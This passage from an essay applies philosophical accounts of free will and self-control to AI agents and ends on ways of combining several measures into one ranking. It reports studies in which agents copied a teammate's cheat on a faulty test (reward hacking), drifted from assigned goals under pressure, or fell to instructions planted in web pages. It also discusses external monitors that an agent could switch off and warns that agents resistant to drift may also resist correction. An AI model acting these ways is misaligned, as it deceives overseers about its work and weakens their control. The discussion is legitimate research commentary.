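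People also invent reasons, which psychologists call confabulation. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers preferred the far-right pair to the far-left one by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Language models have behaved in much the same way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that when the correct answer always came first in a prompt's examples, models followed that pattern in answering new questions.

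People can defend choices they never made. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Participants noticed about a quarter of the swaps at most, and often gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. Lindsey ran a loosely similar test on Claude Opus 4.1. He inserted the word "bread" into one of its replies, where it made no sense, and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model called the word an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into its internal activity before that reply, it accepted the word as intended. The model was apparently checking its earlier internal state as well as the text. This doesn't show that it recognises its own choices better than people do, because an out-of-place word is easier to notice than a swapped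 face.

Confabulation therefore can't show that models lack self-control unless it shows the same about people. To compare the two fairly, researchers would have to give both the same questions with the same hints and count how often each mentions a hint that changed the answer. Someone can also have good control but explain it badly. For example, a tennis player may correct a faulty serve and be wrong about what she changed.

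### Wanting to have different motives

Priya's decision not to act on her wish to be liked is the kind of self-monitoring that philosophers have most often linked to free will. In 1971 Harry Frankfurt proposed that persons differ from other animals in being able to have desires about their desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. Holton's *Free Will XII* gives the example of someone who wants to go to Mexico and also to France. If she goes to France, that desire was effective, and Frankfurt calls a person's effective desire her will. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire. A second-order volition is stronger, because it is a desire that a certain desire be one's will. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who has the second-order desire without the volition, because he wants to feel a craving for a drug so that he can understand his patients but doesn't want the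 craving to make him take it.

Frankfurt compared two addicts who both take the drug. One hates his craving and wants his desire to stay clean to win. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no view about which desire wins. Sider explains in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* that Frankfurt modelled freedom of the will on freedom of action. Someone acts freely if she does what she wants to do, and her will is free if she has the will she wants. The unwilling addict does what his strongest desire moves him to do, but he doesn't have the will he wants. Frankfurt can therefore explain why this addict is unfree, which Hobbes couldn't.

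Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is just another desire, and that being about a desire gives it no special authority. Suppose Priya wants a promotion but wishes she weren't ambitious, and this wish comes only from her father's contempt for ambitious women. It isn't obvious that the wish represents her better than the ambition does. Appealing to a third-order desire, or to any higher one, raises the same question. Watson thought that what matters is whether people act on what they judge to be good, and such a judgment need not be a desire about desires.

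Frankfurt later replied that a desire has authority because the person is wholehearted about it, not because it is higher-order. Someone who checks a sum twice and has no remaining doubt can stop checking, and Priya can likewise stop reflecting once she finds no conflict left in what she wants. This is a fair answer to the regress, but a thoroughly indoctrinated person could be wholehearted too. A measure of self-control can avoid part of this dispute. Even if neither of Priya's wishes has special authority, an agent that examines its motives can find conflicts among them and address them, which a wanton never does.

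It's easy to get a language model to write that it would rather not flatter its users. That statement reflects self-monitoring only if the model is right about its tendencies and can act on its view of them. There is some evidence that models can be right. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found that models which had learned preferences from long training on decisions could come to report those preferences accurately without being trained to report them. The accurate models used more similar internal processing for choosing and reporting than the others did. But a report can also be accurate by coincidence, like a fuel gauge stuck at half when the tank is half full. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary training can produce reports that don't depend on the state they describe,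 and that altering the state during training reduces this problem.

There is less evidence that a model can act on its view of its own tendencies. When Lindsey told models to write a sentence while not thinking about a topic such as aquariums, the internal pattern for that topic was weaker than when he told them to think about it, but still above its usual level. This shows some control over an internal state, but Lindsey, rather than the model, chose what to control. A better test would ask a model known to flatter to assess that tendency, then measure whether it flatters less on later tasks. Comparing it with a copy that had read the same criticism of another model would show whether the self-assessment made the difference.

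### Monitoring by a separate program

Companies often run a second program that reads what an agent is about to do and blocks anything dangerous. The combined system makes fewer mistakes, but it's less clear that the agent monitors itself any better. Whether the monitor runs inside or outside the agent doesn't settle this. Dennett argues that the brain has no central controller either, and the parts of a person that catch slips of the tongue may be separate from those that plan sentences.

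A more useful test is what the agent can do with the monitor's findings. A diabetic who wears a glucose sensor uses its readings to decide whether to eat, so the sensor can reasonably be counted as part of her self-care. If the sensor sent its readings only to her insurer, it would be the insurer's way of monitoring her. Likewise, a filter that silently deletes an agent's purchases is part of the company's control over the agent. If the filter instead flags a suspected problem to the agent, and the agent can check the warning and revise its plan, the filter is part of the agent's self-monitoring. Engineers could do the same with the statistical tools that found changes Ferrara's models couldn't report, by feeding the readings back to the model.

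Many cases fall in between. An agent might receive warnings but be unable to dispute them, or it might decide for itself when to have a second model check its work. The case for calling the monitoring the agent's own is stronger the more it serves goals the agent is pursuing, and the more the agent can adjust it when it proves unreliable. Because an agent that can adjust its monitor can also switch it off, the company may have good reason to keep its own filter as well.

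## How well a system holds to its purpose against distraction

An agent can notice that it has drifted from its task and still not return to it, just as a student can notice that she is reading the news an hour before a deadline and keep reading. Holding to a purpose therefore takes more than self-monitoring, and how much more depends on what is distracting the agent.

### Four kinds of diversion

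Lena, a biologist, has to finish a grant application by Friday. A lawnmower outside her window breaks her concentration (a distraction, unrelated to her task). A friend invites her to a concert on Thursday evening (a temptation, or competing goal). Her colleagues are breaking the rules by pasting last year's text into their applications, and she feels inclined to do the same (social pressure). A rival falsely tells her that the deadline has moved to Monday (manipulation, a diversion someone else designed).

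These diversions differ in whether they give Lena a reason to change course. The lawnmower gives her none, and the concert gives her one that isn't good enough. Temptations don't always give a reason. Kaiserman notes that many addicts want a drug while knowing that it will bring them neither pleasure nor satisfaction. Her colleagues' behavior is often good evidence, and if they all ran out of the building, she should probably follow them. Manipulation is the most direct threat to self-control as Dennett understood it, because the rival, unlike the lawnmower, can see whether the lie has worked and try another if it hasn't.

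AI agents face all four. For example, outsiders can manipulate agents by planting instructions in the web pages and emails that agents read. Agents have become better at ignoring these instructions but are not immune to them.

### Resolutions and the marshmallow

In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Richard Holton suggests that weakness of will is a failure to persist in one's resolutions. Philosophers have traditionally identified it with acting against one's own best judgement. A resolution is an intention that someone forms to withstand inclinations she expects to have later. If Lena decides to stay in on Thursday because she knows her friends will ask her out, her intention is a resolution. Her intention to have soup for lunch is not, because she doesn't expect to be tempted to abandon it.

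People need resolutions because temptation can change their judgement as well as their desires. By Thursday evening, Lena may sincerely believe that the application is almost finished and that a concert would refresh her. If she goes, she acts on her judgement at the time, so on the traditional account she is not weak-willed. To cover such cases, Cohen and Handfield (2010), in *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will*, add resolve, the capacity to maintain one's intentions, as a separate rational capacity.

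In his lecture notes *Strength of Will*, Holton (2009) separates two easily confused principles. The first forbids forming an intention that you expect you ought to reconsider and revise when the time comes. The second forbids forming an intention that you expect you would rightly revise if you did reconsider it. Lena's resolution can satisfy the first and break the second, since she may expect that if she thought it over on Thursday, she would decide to go to the concert. A defender of resolutions therefore has to reject the second principle and say that it can be rational for her not to reopen the question, even if she would change her mind on reflection. But she should reopen it if her mother is taken ill. Ginet explains in a review of *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* that Holton counts only the unreasonable revision of a resolution as weakness.

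Holton analyses a resolution as a pair of intentions, one to do something and another not to let temptation deflect the first. In *Reconsidering Resolutions*, Liberman (2016) objects that the second intention is just as open to temptation as the first. If the concert can change Lena's mind about staying in, it can presumably also change her mind about sticking to her decision. The objection also applies to language models, because an instruction to let nothing change the goal is only more text in the model's input, alongside the text that distracts it.

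Someone may also hold out without much resolve, like Kaiserman's child, who resisted the marshmallow partly because nothing happened to distract her. Another child might hold out just as long with a cartoon playing, and we could learn which child had more self-control only by playing the cartoon to both. A child who covers the marshmallow with a napkin, by contrast, creates the favourable conditions herself. In the psychologist Walter Mischel's experiments, children did wait longer when the treats were out of sight. Similarly, an AI agent that closed irrelevant files before starting work would deserve more credit than one whose user had already closed them.

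### Irrelevant information

A single irrelevant sentence could confuse the language models of a few years ago. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 school arithmetic problems that the models of the time could solve and added one sentence to each. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years. The added sentence is about Claire's father and doesn't change the answer, which is that Jessica is 24 now. The added sentences reduced one OpenAI model's accuracy from 95 to 72 per cent when it reasoned step by step. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised its accuracy to 78 per cent.

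Shi and colleagues also counted how many problems a model solved no matter which sentence they added. With basic prompting methods, the model solved at most 18 out of 100 in this way. That score exaggerates how often the model failed, because each problem had about 40 versions and a single failure ruled it out. A model with an independent 98 per cent chance of solving each version would solve all 40 about 45 per cent of the time.

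Newer models are much steadier on average, but an average can hide large changes on individual questions. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of questions from four tests, and asked each question 20 times with this gibberish and 20 times without it. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with its reasoning turned off, changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any test, but the researchers found large changes in both directions on individual questions. If gibberish raises the chance of a right answer from 50 to 80 per cent on one question and lowers it from 80 to 50 per cent on another, the average stays the same. On a test of graduate-level science, accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 12 points for GPT-5.5 and by 53 points for Mistral Large 3, after a correction for chance.

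The improved answers are as much a sign of poor control as the ones that got worse, because the model, like the child with the marshmallow, succeeded partly because of something irrelevant to its task.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports bigger effects, with average losses ranging from about 9 to nearly 80 per cent. For most models, the most harmful distractors were "hard negatives", passages that resemble useful evidence but don't help. These are presumably harder to dismiss than gibberish. Models with tools such as a search engine did worse than models without them, because they treated distracting passages as reliable and then ran more searches based on them. An agent does have to rely on some search results, though, or searching would be of little use.

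### Competing goals

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested how well language-model agents resisted temptation while managing a simulated investment fund. The instructions set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The agents then received messages that favoured a competing goal, such as profit. News articles described the success of rival funds, and stakeholders complained about returns, but no message told an agent to change its goal. The researchers measured drift by comparing each run with one that had no such pressure. If an agent normally put 80 per cent of its budget into stocks that served its goal but only 60 per cent under pressure, its drift was 0.2.

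When the researchers simply told the agents to maximise profit, the drift of the four models ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. It nearly disappeared when the researchers added that profit was the agent's "one and only goal". So the written equivalent of a resolution can work, despite Liberman's objection. But the researchers wrote it, so its success is weak evidence that an agent could protect its own goals. In a better test, researchers would tell the agent what pressures to expect, let it write a note to itself and measure whether the note helped.

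Some of the drift may not have been a failure of control. The researchers found that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, for example by explaining how a change of strategy would help pension funds. A human fund manager who took such a message into account would not obviously be weak-willed, unless her instructions clearly ruled it out.

In a harder version, the agents had to pursue profit temporarily as a means to an end and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly even after 64 rounds, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. With equally firm instructions, the agents generally drifted more when they had to change what they were doing than when they only had to continue. Arike and colleagues suspect that the agents had stayed on course partly by repeating their own earlier moves, which would make their steadiness more like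 habit than commitment to the goal.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift over 30 rounds of pressure. They then had these models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the original goal. Although a person who inherited such a portfolio might also wonder whether her predecessor had known something she didn't, the instructions still stated the goal, and some of the models identified it correctly but failed to pursue it.

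### A teammate's cheating

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on social pressure, from 17 experiments. Agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty and would fail correct code. The instructions forbade them to write code aimed at particular tests and told them to stop and explain if a task was impossible. An agent cheated if it wrote code that gave the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

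Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Other agents could read a record of their teammates' work. If the record contained only honest work, 4 per cent of them cheated, but if it contained a cheat labelled as accepted, 94 per cent did. The effect persisted when agents were given a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had been empty.

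The agents may have copied the cheat because its acceptance looked like permission, or because they learned how to do it from the record. Vaid found signs of both. When lone agents read only that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, which didn't teach them a method, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, so the agents had little reason to think cheating was allowed, yet 59 of the 172 that saw a cheat still cheated.

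Warnings helped most when nobody had yet accepted the cheat. After an honest teammate warned the others about the faulty test, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the record had no label, compared with 82 per cent when it labelled the cheat as accepted.

In many workplaces, what a supervisor accepts is good evidence of what the rules mean, so an agent that takes account of it isn't simply weak. But the written rule in these experiments was explicit, and Claude Opus 5.5 followed it, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted. Luna's good behaviour when alone, like the child's success with the marshmallow, depended on nobody setting a bad example. An agent's conduct when working alone is therefore a poor guide to how firmly it holds to a rule.

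### Steadiness and rigidity

Agents can also fail by staying on course when new information should change it. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the instructions for a task one piece at a time. In one task, a user asks how long Jay will need to make 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, which would take three hours, but the user then adds that 2 melt every 15 minutes, which raises the answer to five hours.

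In more than 200,000 simulated conversations, the models did 39 per cent worse on average when they received instructions in pieces than when they received the original instructions all at once. Combining the pieces in one message restored about 95 per cent of the original performance, so the rewording was not the main problem. The models tended to answer too early, guess at missing details and then rely on their own first answers. They often stuck to a course after the user had given them a reason to change it. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the losses to a breakdown in the interaction between user and model, not to a lack of ability. They reduced the losses considerably by having another component rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions.

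Steadiness adds to an agent's control only if the agent ignores what is irrelevant and responds to what is relevant. An agent that nothing can divert is rigid, which is not the kind of control compatibilists have in mind. A chess program never abandons a game for something else, but only because chess positions are its only input. A wasp that checks its burrow forty times is also hard to divert.

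Testers therefore need to measure two rates. Suppose they send two systems a mixture of distractions and good reasons to change course.

| System | Distractions ignored | Good reasons ignored | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| B | 75% | 10% | 65 points |

System A is better at ignoring distractions, and System B is better at responding to good reasons. Neither rate is enough to rank the systems, because a system that never changed course would score perfectly on the first, and one that changed course after every message would score perfectly on the second. A more informative measure is how often a system changes course for good reasons minus how often it does so for distractions. Both of those extreme systems would score zero, because the measure reflects how well a system tells good reasons from distractions.

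System B is much better than System A at telling good reasons to change course from distractions, but it isn't better for every job. Suppose each system receives 1,000 messages, of which 20 contain a good reason to change course and the rest are distractions. System A follows 49 distractions and misses 16 good reasons, while System B follows 245 distractions and misses 2 good reasons. System B is the better choice only if missing a good reason is more than 14 times as bad as following a distraction, which may be true in a hospital but not in a mailroom. But a system doesn't become freer by changing jobs, so its self-control shouldn't be measured by its usefulness in a particular job.

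Menon and colleagues found that a model can be steady without being responsive. Qwen3-235B, an open model, showed almost no drift during 30 rounds of pressure, so it would have scored nearly full marks on a test of steadiness alone. But when the researchers rewrote its instructions partway through another test, changing the goal from profit to low emissions, it consistently kept pursuing profit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the same with its reasoning turned off but usually adopted the new goal with its reasoning turned on. The researchers did not announce the change, which made the test harder, because a model had to detect that its instructions no longer matched its earlier conduct.

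"Steadiness" can mean either goal persistence or preference rigidity, which Boddy and Joseph (2025) treat as different dimensions of agency in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*. An agent with high goal persistence keeps pursuing its goal despite obstacles and changes its approach when the first one fails. An agent with high preference rigidity keeps the same preferences and decision habits across tasks, whatever each one requires. A climber who reaches the summit by a third route after two have failed is persistent without being rigid. Boddy and Joseph suggest that an agent running critical infrastructure should also be persistent but not rigid. They propose measuring both dimensions from a model's internal activity but have not yet tested the idea.

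This distinction explains how an agent can be both steady and flexible, but it leaves out reasons to give up the goal itself. An agent that kept trying new ways to raise profits after its owner had told it to cut emissions instead would be persistent and flexible about means, but it would still ignore the reason that mattered most. Holton's account handles such cases better, since it implies that Lena should hold out against the inclinations her resolution was meant to defeat, but not against the news that the funder has cancelled the grant.

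### Holding to a bad goal

People can hold firmly to bad purposes. A burglar who has resolved to rob a house on Sunday may resist tiredness, nerves and an invitation to a party. Her act can still be fully free on Kaiserman's account, which doesn't require good values. This seems right, since we could hardly blame the burglar if pursuing a bad goal were enough to make her unfree.

Resolve can also work against an agent's own judgement. *Strong-willed Akrasia* uses such cases to argue that strength of will is not simply a virtue. Suppose the burglar comes to believe that the robbery would be wrong but carries it out anyway because she has resolved to. Her will is strong, but she has less control than a burglar who would have stopped, because her new belief doesn't affect what she does.

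In a second simulation, Menon and colleagues told agents to order the queue in an emergency department by putting insured patients first. Part of the pressure to do otherwise came from patient deaths, since each critically ill patient had a 20 per cent chance of dying at every step. Most of the newer models largely followed the instruction, which counted as success. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning followed it less well.

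The scores don't show which agents had more self-control. An agent that kept insured patients first might have weighed the deaths and deferred to the hospital, or it might never have treated the deaths as relevant. It might also have recognised that the patients were imaginary. Testers could learn more by adding a rule that allowed exceptions for critically ill patients. An agent that still never made an exception would be rigid, even if it had followed the original instruction faithfully.

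An agent with a bad goal is more dangerous if it is steady, whether or not it is free. Menon and colleagues warn that agents which resist drift may also resist correction. System A, for example, ignores 80 per cent of good reasons to change course, and it would probably ignore most of its owners' reasons for stopping it.

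## Whether the separate measures yield one ranking

One agent may plan a week of work but stop following a rule as soon as a teammate breaks it, while another looks only one step ahead but follows every rule it receives. To say which is freer, we have to combine how they rank on separate measures, and it isn't obvious that we can.

### Profiles of the five systems

A freedom profile lists how a system does on each measure, without combining them. In the table below, "known" means the entry follows from how the system works, "measured" means it comes from experiments, and "estimate" means it is an informed guess. A blank means there is no usable evidence. Sensitivity to reasons has no column because a system needs it to do well on any of the four measures.

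| System | Planning ahead | Weighing options | Monitoring itself | Telling reasons from distractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | None (known) | None (known) | None, unless it has a fault sensor (known) | None (known) |
| Chess program | Many moves, in chess only (known) | Dozens of moves, in chess only (known) | Almost none (estimate) | Blank |
| Chatbot | A few words within a reply (measured), further if it writes a plan (estimate) | Blank | Partial and unreliable (measured) | Good on average, erratic on single questions (measured) |
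| Language-model agent | Days (estimate) | Blank | Corrects many of its own mistakes (estimate) | Excellent to poor, depending on the model (measured) |
| Adult human | Decades (estimate) | Several at a time (estimate) | Partial and unreliable (measured) | Blank |

The blanks have different causes. Researchers have measured how varied language models' answers are, but not how many options the models compare before answering. Nobody has given people the tests of distraction that agents have taken. The chess program can't take those tests because its only input is chess positions. A thermostat could take a simple version but would fail, because a lamp warming its thermometer has the same effect on it as a warm room.

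### What dominance settles

One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Anyone who accepts the measures should accept that the dominating system is freer, whatever weight each measure deserves.

An ordinary thermostat ranks below the other four systems. The chess program probably ranks below the chatbot, the agent and the human, but only if we test planning and choice across many kinds of situation, because it would beat nearly everyone at chess.

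The remaining three pairs are harder to rank. An agent plans further than a chatbot built on the same model, and it can catch more of its mistakes because it sees the results of its actions. But *Lost in the Noise* found that models with tools coped worse with distracting passages than models without them, so the agent may do worse on at least one measure. An adult human plans further than any agent, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, and we don't know whether people would do as well. A person probably dominates a chatbot, though that verdict also depends on guessing the missing measurements.

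Dominance is a very cautious test. Suppose we add a fault sensor to the thermostat and compare it with a chess program that searches millions of positions but never checks its own working. The thermostat is now better on one measure, so neither system dominates the other and we can't rank them by dominance. D'Ambrosio and Hedden object to dominance as a complete account of words like "healthier" because it leads to "rampant incompleteness".

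Even when dominance ranks every pair, the result may be of little use. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) grades a thermostat, a self-driving car, a robotic gripper, a language model and a human on how they generate actions, represent the effects of actions and adapt. Dominance on these grades gives a single order, from lowest to highest: thermostat, language model, car, gripper, human. The gripper ranks above the language model because it represents what its movements do to objects and updates its settings after a failed grasp, whereas the paper credits the language model only with representing correlations and adapting to the current conversation.

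Few people would call a robotic gripper a fuller agent than a language model. The three measures leave out the range of situations a system can handle, and the gripper does very badly on that. Changing a single grade could also undo the order. If we think a language model can work out what would have happened had someone acted differently, we should grade it above the gripper for representing effects. The gripper would still have the higher grade for adapting, so we could no longer rank one above the other.

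### How weights decide the rest

When neither agent dominates the other, we can score both on each measure, multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. Suppose two agents have these scores out of 100.

| Agent | Planning | Options | Self-monitoring | Steadiness | Total with equal weights | Total with half the weight on steadiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent | 90 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 60 | 50 |
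| Scheduling agent | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 55 | 60 |

Steadiness here means the ability to tell good reasons to change course from distractions. If all four measures get equal weight, the research agent ranks as freer. If steadiness gets half the weight and the other three share the rest equally, the scheduling agent does. The order switches when steadiness has a third of the weight. Both weightings seem reasonable. Someone who thinks of freedom mainly as the power to foresee and choose might favour equal weights, while someone who worries, as Dennett did, about other people manipulating an agent might give steadiness more.

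D'Ambrosio and Hedden suggest treating such comparisons as vague. On this view, "the research agent is freer" is determinately true if every acceptable weighting puts it ahead, determinately false if none does, and neither if only some do. They are inclined to think that one of the two agents is at least as free as the other even when it is indeterminate which. A defender of dominance would instead say that neither agent is at least as free as the other. The practical result is much the same for someone trying to rank them.

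Considering a range of weightings is still more useful than relying on dominance alone. If every defensible weighting puts the chess program above the thermostat with the fault sensor, we can rank them without choosing a weighting. People still disagree about which weightings are defensible, but they may agree on how to rank most pairs.

### Three agents in a circle

Weights and scores are hard to justify. We can avoid them by calling one system freer than another if it does better on most measures, but this method doesn't always produce a ranking. Suppose three agents rank A, B, C on the first measure, B, C, A on the second, and C, A, B on the third. Then A does better than B on two of the three measures, B does better than C on two, and C does better than A on two, so the agents can't be put in order from most to least free.

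| Agent | Planning | Self-monitoring | Steadiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Booking agent | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| Email agent | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

The coding agent beats the booking agent on planning and steadiness, and the booking agent beats the email agent on planning and self-monitoring. The coding agent should therefore be freer than the email agent, but the email agent beats it on self-monitoring and steadiness. The ranking is circular, so no agent is the freest. The Marquis de Condorcet found the same pattern in elections in the eighteenth century, with voters in place of measures.

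A few philosophers accept circles of this kind for "better than" (D'Ambrosio and Hedden cite Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin), but most think that if one thing is better than a second and the second is better than a third, the first must be better than the third. The same presumably holds for "freer than". Majority comparison also has the weakness of counting every measure equally. Fairness is a reason to give voters equal votes, but it is no reason to give measures equal weight.

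Another rule that uses only rankings gives points for places. It has a different fault, which is that adding other agents can reverse the order of two agents that haven't changed. Suppose agent X beats agent Y on planning and self-monitoring but loses to it on steadiness. If the winner on each measure gets one point, X wins by two to one. Two weaker agents then join the comparison. X and Y still take first and second place on planning and self-monitoring, but on steadiness Y comes first, the new agents second and third, and X last. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, X has 6 points and Y has 7, so Y now ranks as freer than X.

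### Arrow's theorem for measures

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every rule of this kind has some such fault. His theorem concerned ways of combining individual preferences into a social ranking. D’Ambrosio and Hedden restate it for properties with several dimensions, with dimensions in place of individuals and the things we are ranking in place of the options. Applied to freedom, the conditions are these:

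- Each measure tells us only the order of the systems, and we can't compare amounts on one measure with amounts on another.
- The overall ranking covers every pair and contains no circles.
- The rule works for any combination of standings on the measures.
- A system that is better than another on every measure is freer overall.
- How two systems rank against each other depends only on their own standings, and not on those of other systems.
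- No single measure always prevails, in the sense that a system which is better on it is always freer overall.

With at least three systems and a finite number of measures, no rule satisfies all of these conditions. Ranking each pair by which system wins on more measures can produce cycles, with A above B, B above C, and C above A. Giving systems points for their place on each measure lets other systems affect how two compare. Ranking one system above another only when it does at least as well on every measure leaves some pairs unranked. Ranking by steadiness alone would avoid these problems, but a slightly steadier agent would then always count as freer, even if it couldn't plan beyond the next minute.

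Because people use words like "healthy" without much trouble, D'Ambrosio and Hedden conclude that at least one condition must fail, rather than that such words are incoherent. For freedom, the most promising response is to deny that the measures give only rankings. Planning horizons can be measured in hours, and testers can count how many planted errors an agent corrects. If we can also say that a certain gain on one measure matters as much as a certain gain on another, weighted sums satisfy all the remaining conditions.

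To combine the measures into one ranking, someone has to decide how much of one is worth a given amount of another, such as how many more hours of foresight are worth as much as correcting one more error in ten. That number of hours can't be fixed, because extra foresight matters less to an agent that already sees far ahead. We could use the logarithm of the hours, so that each doubling counts equally, but that is also a choice that the measurements don't determine.

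Multiplying the scores removes the need for comparable units. Suppose we raise the planning horizon in hours to a power that reflects its importance, then multiply the result by the share of errors corrected, raised to its own power. Switching from hours to minutes multiplies every system's product by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change. But we still have to choose the powers, and a zero on any measure makes the whole product zero, so a chess program with no self-monitoring would tie with a thermostat.

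Multiplying also requires that no score be negative, but the difference score for steadiness can be. For example, an agent that follows 30 per cent of good reasons and 40 per cent of distractions scores minus 10. D'Ambrosio and Hedden report a proof by the economists Kai-yuen Tsui and John Weymark that, once scores can be negative, no rule of this general kind can stop one measure from overriding the others every time.

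Another difficulty is that the measures may use different types of scale. Hedden and Nebel argue that combining such measures seems impossible only if we take too restrictive a view of measurement. If they are right, mixed scales don't rule out an overall ranking, although we would still have to find the right one.

We can also restrict the cases, since a rule need not handle combinations of scores that never occur. For example, we needn't worry much about how to rank a person with superb verbal reasoning and almost no spatial reasoning if hardly anyone is like that. Restricting the cases is less safe for machines, because engineers regularly build systems with lopsided profiles, such as the chess program. D'Ambrosio and Hedden add that impossibility results also hold for many restricted sets of cases, so the restriction has to be of the right kind.

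Finally, we can accept a partial order, which leaves some pairs of agents unranked. We then may not be able to say which of two very different agents is freer, which is probably what a buyer, regulator or philosopher wanted to know. But we also don't have to invent a single set of weights for the measures. For freedom this seems the better choice, as long as we compare agents under a range of weightings and rank one above the other when it comes out ahead under all of them. If we relied on dominance alone, we couldn't rank any pair in which each agent scores higher on some measure.

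### Dung's profiles of agency

The philosopher Leonard Dung takes roughly this approach to agency in *Understanding Artificial Agency*. He describes each system by its position on five dimensions and thinks it need not be meaningful to ask which of two systems has more agency overall.

The first dimension is goal-directedness. A system is slightly goal-directed if ascribing goals to it helps predict what it does, as with a chess program. It is more goal-directed if it represents the outcomes of its actions and chooses actions by the value of those outcomes, as Drescher's choice machines do.

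The second is autonomy, by which Dung means acting without being prompted by someone else. ChatGPT starts only when a user sends a message, whereas a cat needs no prompt. A highly autonomous system also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designers built in. The third is efficacy, Dung's term for the ability to affect the world directly. An unaided language model lacks it, because its text changes nothing until someone acts on it. The fourth is long-term planning, which requires the system to have learned that some outcomes help bring about others.

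The last dimension is acting for reasons. On Dung's account, a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them. Humans can do this, and perhaps some intelligent animals can too.

All of this assumes a minimum of goal-directedness. Dung wouldn't count a robot that moved entirely at random as an agent, even if it acted without anyone's help. Beyond that minimum, a system can be high on any of the other dimensions and low on the rest. Dung suggests that someone who says system A has more agency than system B may have one dimension in mind. Taken literally, he says, the statement is true if A dominates B, meaning that A is at least as high on all five dimensions and higher on at least one.

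Two of Dung's dimensions, planning and acting for reasons, also belong in a profile of freedom. Autonomy and efficacy are less suitable because they mix abilities with permissions. Dung gives a system high efficacy only if it can act successfully in the physical world without human assistance or monitoring, so a warehouse robot's efficacy may rise merely because a company stops supervising it. He also accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, have less agency. That is plausible for agency, but such a person may deliberate as carefully and resist pressure as firmly as before. She has far fewer options, but it would be strange to say that she has lost self-control.

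Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, also prefer profiles to a single scale, but they list seven capacities. They give low profiles to both a sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place on a reef to settle, and a robot vacuum cleaner, which learns the layout of a room. They count planning and self-monitoring as one capacity, while Dung has no separate dimension for self-monitoring. So people who refuse to combine the measures still have to choose what to measure, and that choice can determine which system dominates. If we dropped self-monitoring from the freedom profile, the thermostat's fault sensor would no longer prevent another system from dominating it.

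### The comparison with levels of consciousness

Consciousness researchers have had a similar argument. Doctors and scientists often speak of levels of consciousness, with coma and deep anaesthesia at the bottom and full alertness at the top. In 2016 the philosophers Tim Bayne and Jakob Hohwy and the neuroscientist Adrian Owen argued that no single scale can describe these states, because they differ in several ways, including what a person can experience and what she can use the experience for. For instance, neither a dreamer nor a sedated patient is clearly more conscious than the other. The dreamer may have vivid and complicated experiences that she can't use to guide her movements, while the patient may experience much less but squeeze the doctor's hand when asked.

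Bayne and his colleagues also doubted that consciousness comes in degrees, since a creature seems either to have experiences or to have none. Their argument about several dimensions applies to freedom too, but this doubt doesn't apply if freedom is a kind of control, because each of the four measures comes in degrees.

Hospitals nevertheless use a single score, the Glasgow Coma Scale, which adds points for how well a patient opens her eyes, speaks and moves. The total, from 3 to 15, is quick to communicate and helps predict who will recover. But patients with the same total can have quite different chances of survival depending on where they lost points, so doctors often record the three separate scores as well. A single score for freedom could have the same limited use even if it didn't measure one underlying thing.

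### If the measures rise together

A critic can reply that mixed cases matter little if they are rare. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and he proposed that a general factor lay behind their results. If, similarly, systems that plan further ahead usually also monitor themselves better and resist distraction better, most weightings will produce nearly the same order, and a single number will lose little information.

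Different tests of AI models' abilities tend to rank the models similarly. The research organisation Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks, or standard tests, rank models, and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was still 0.68 between tests of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding.

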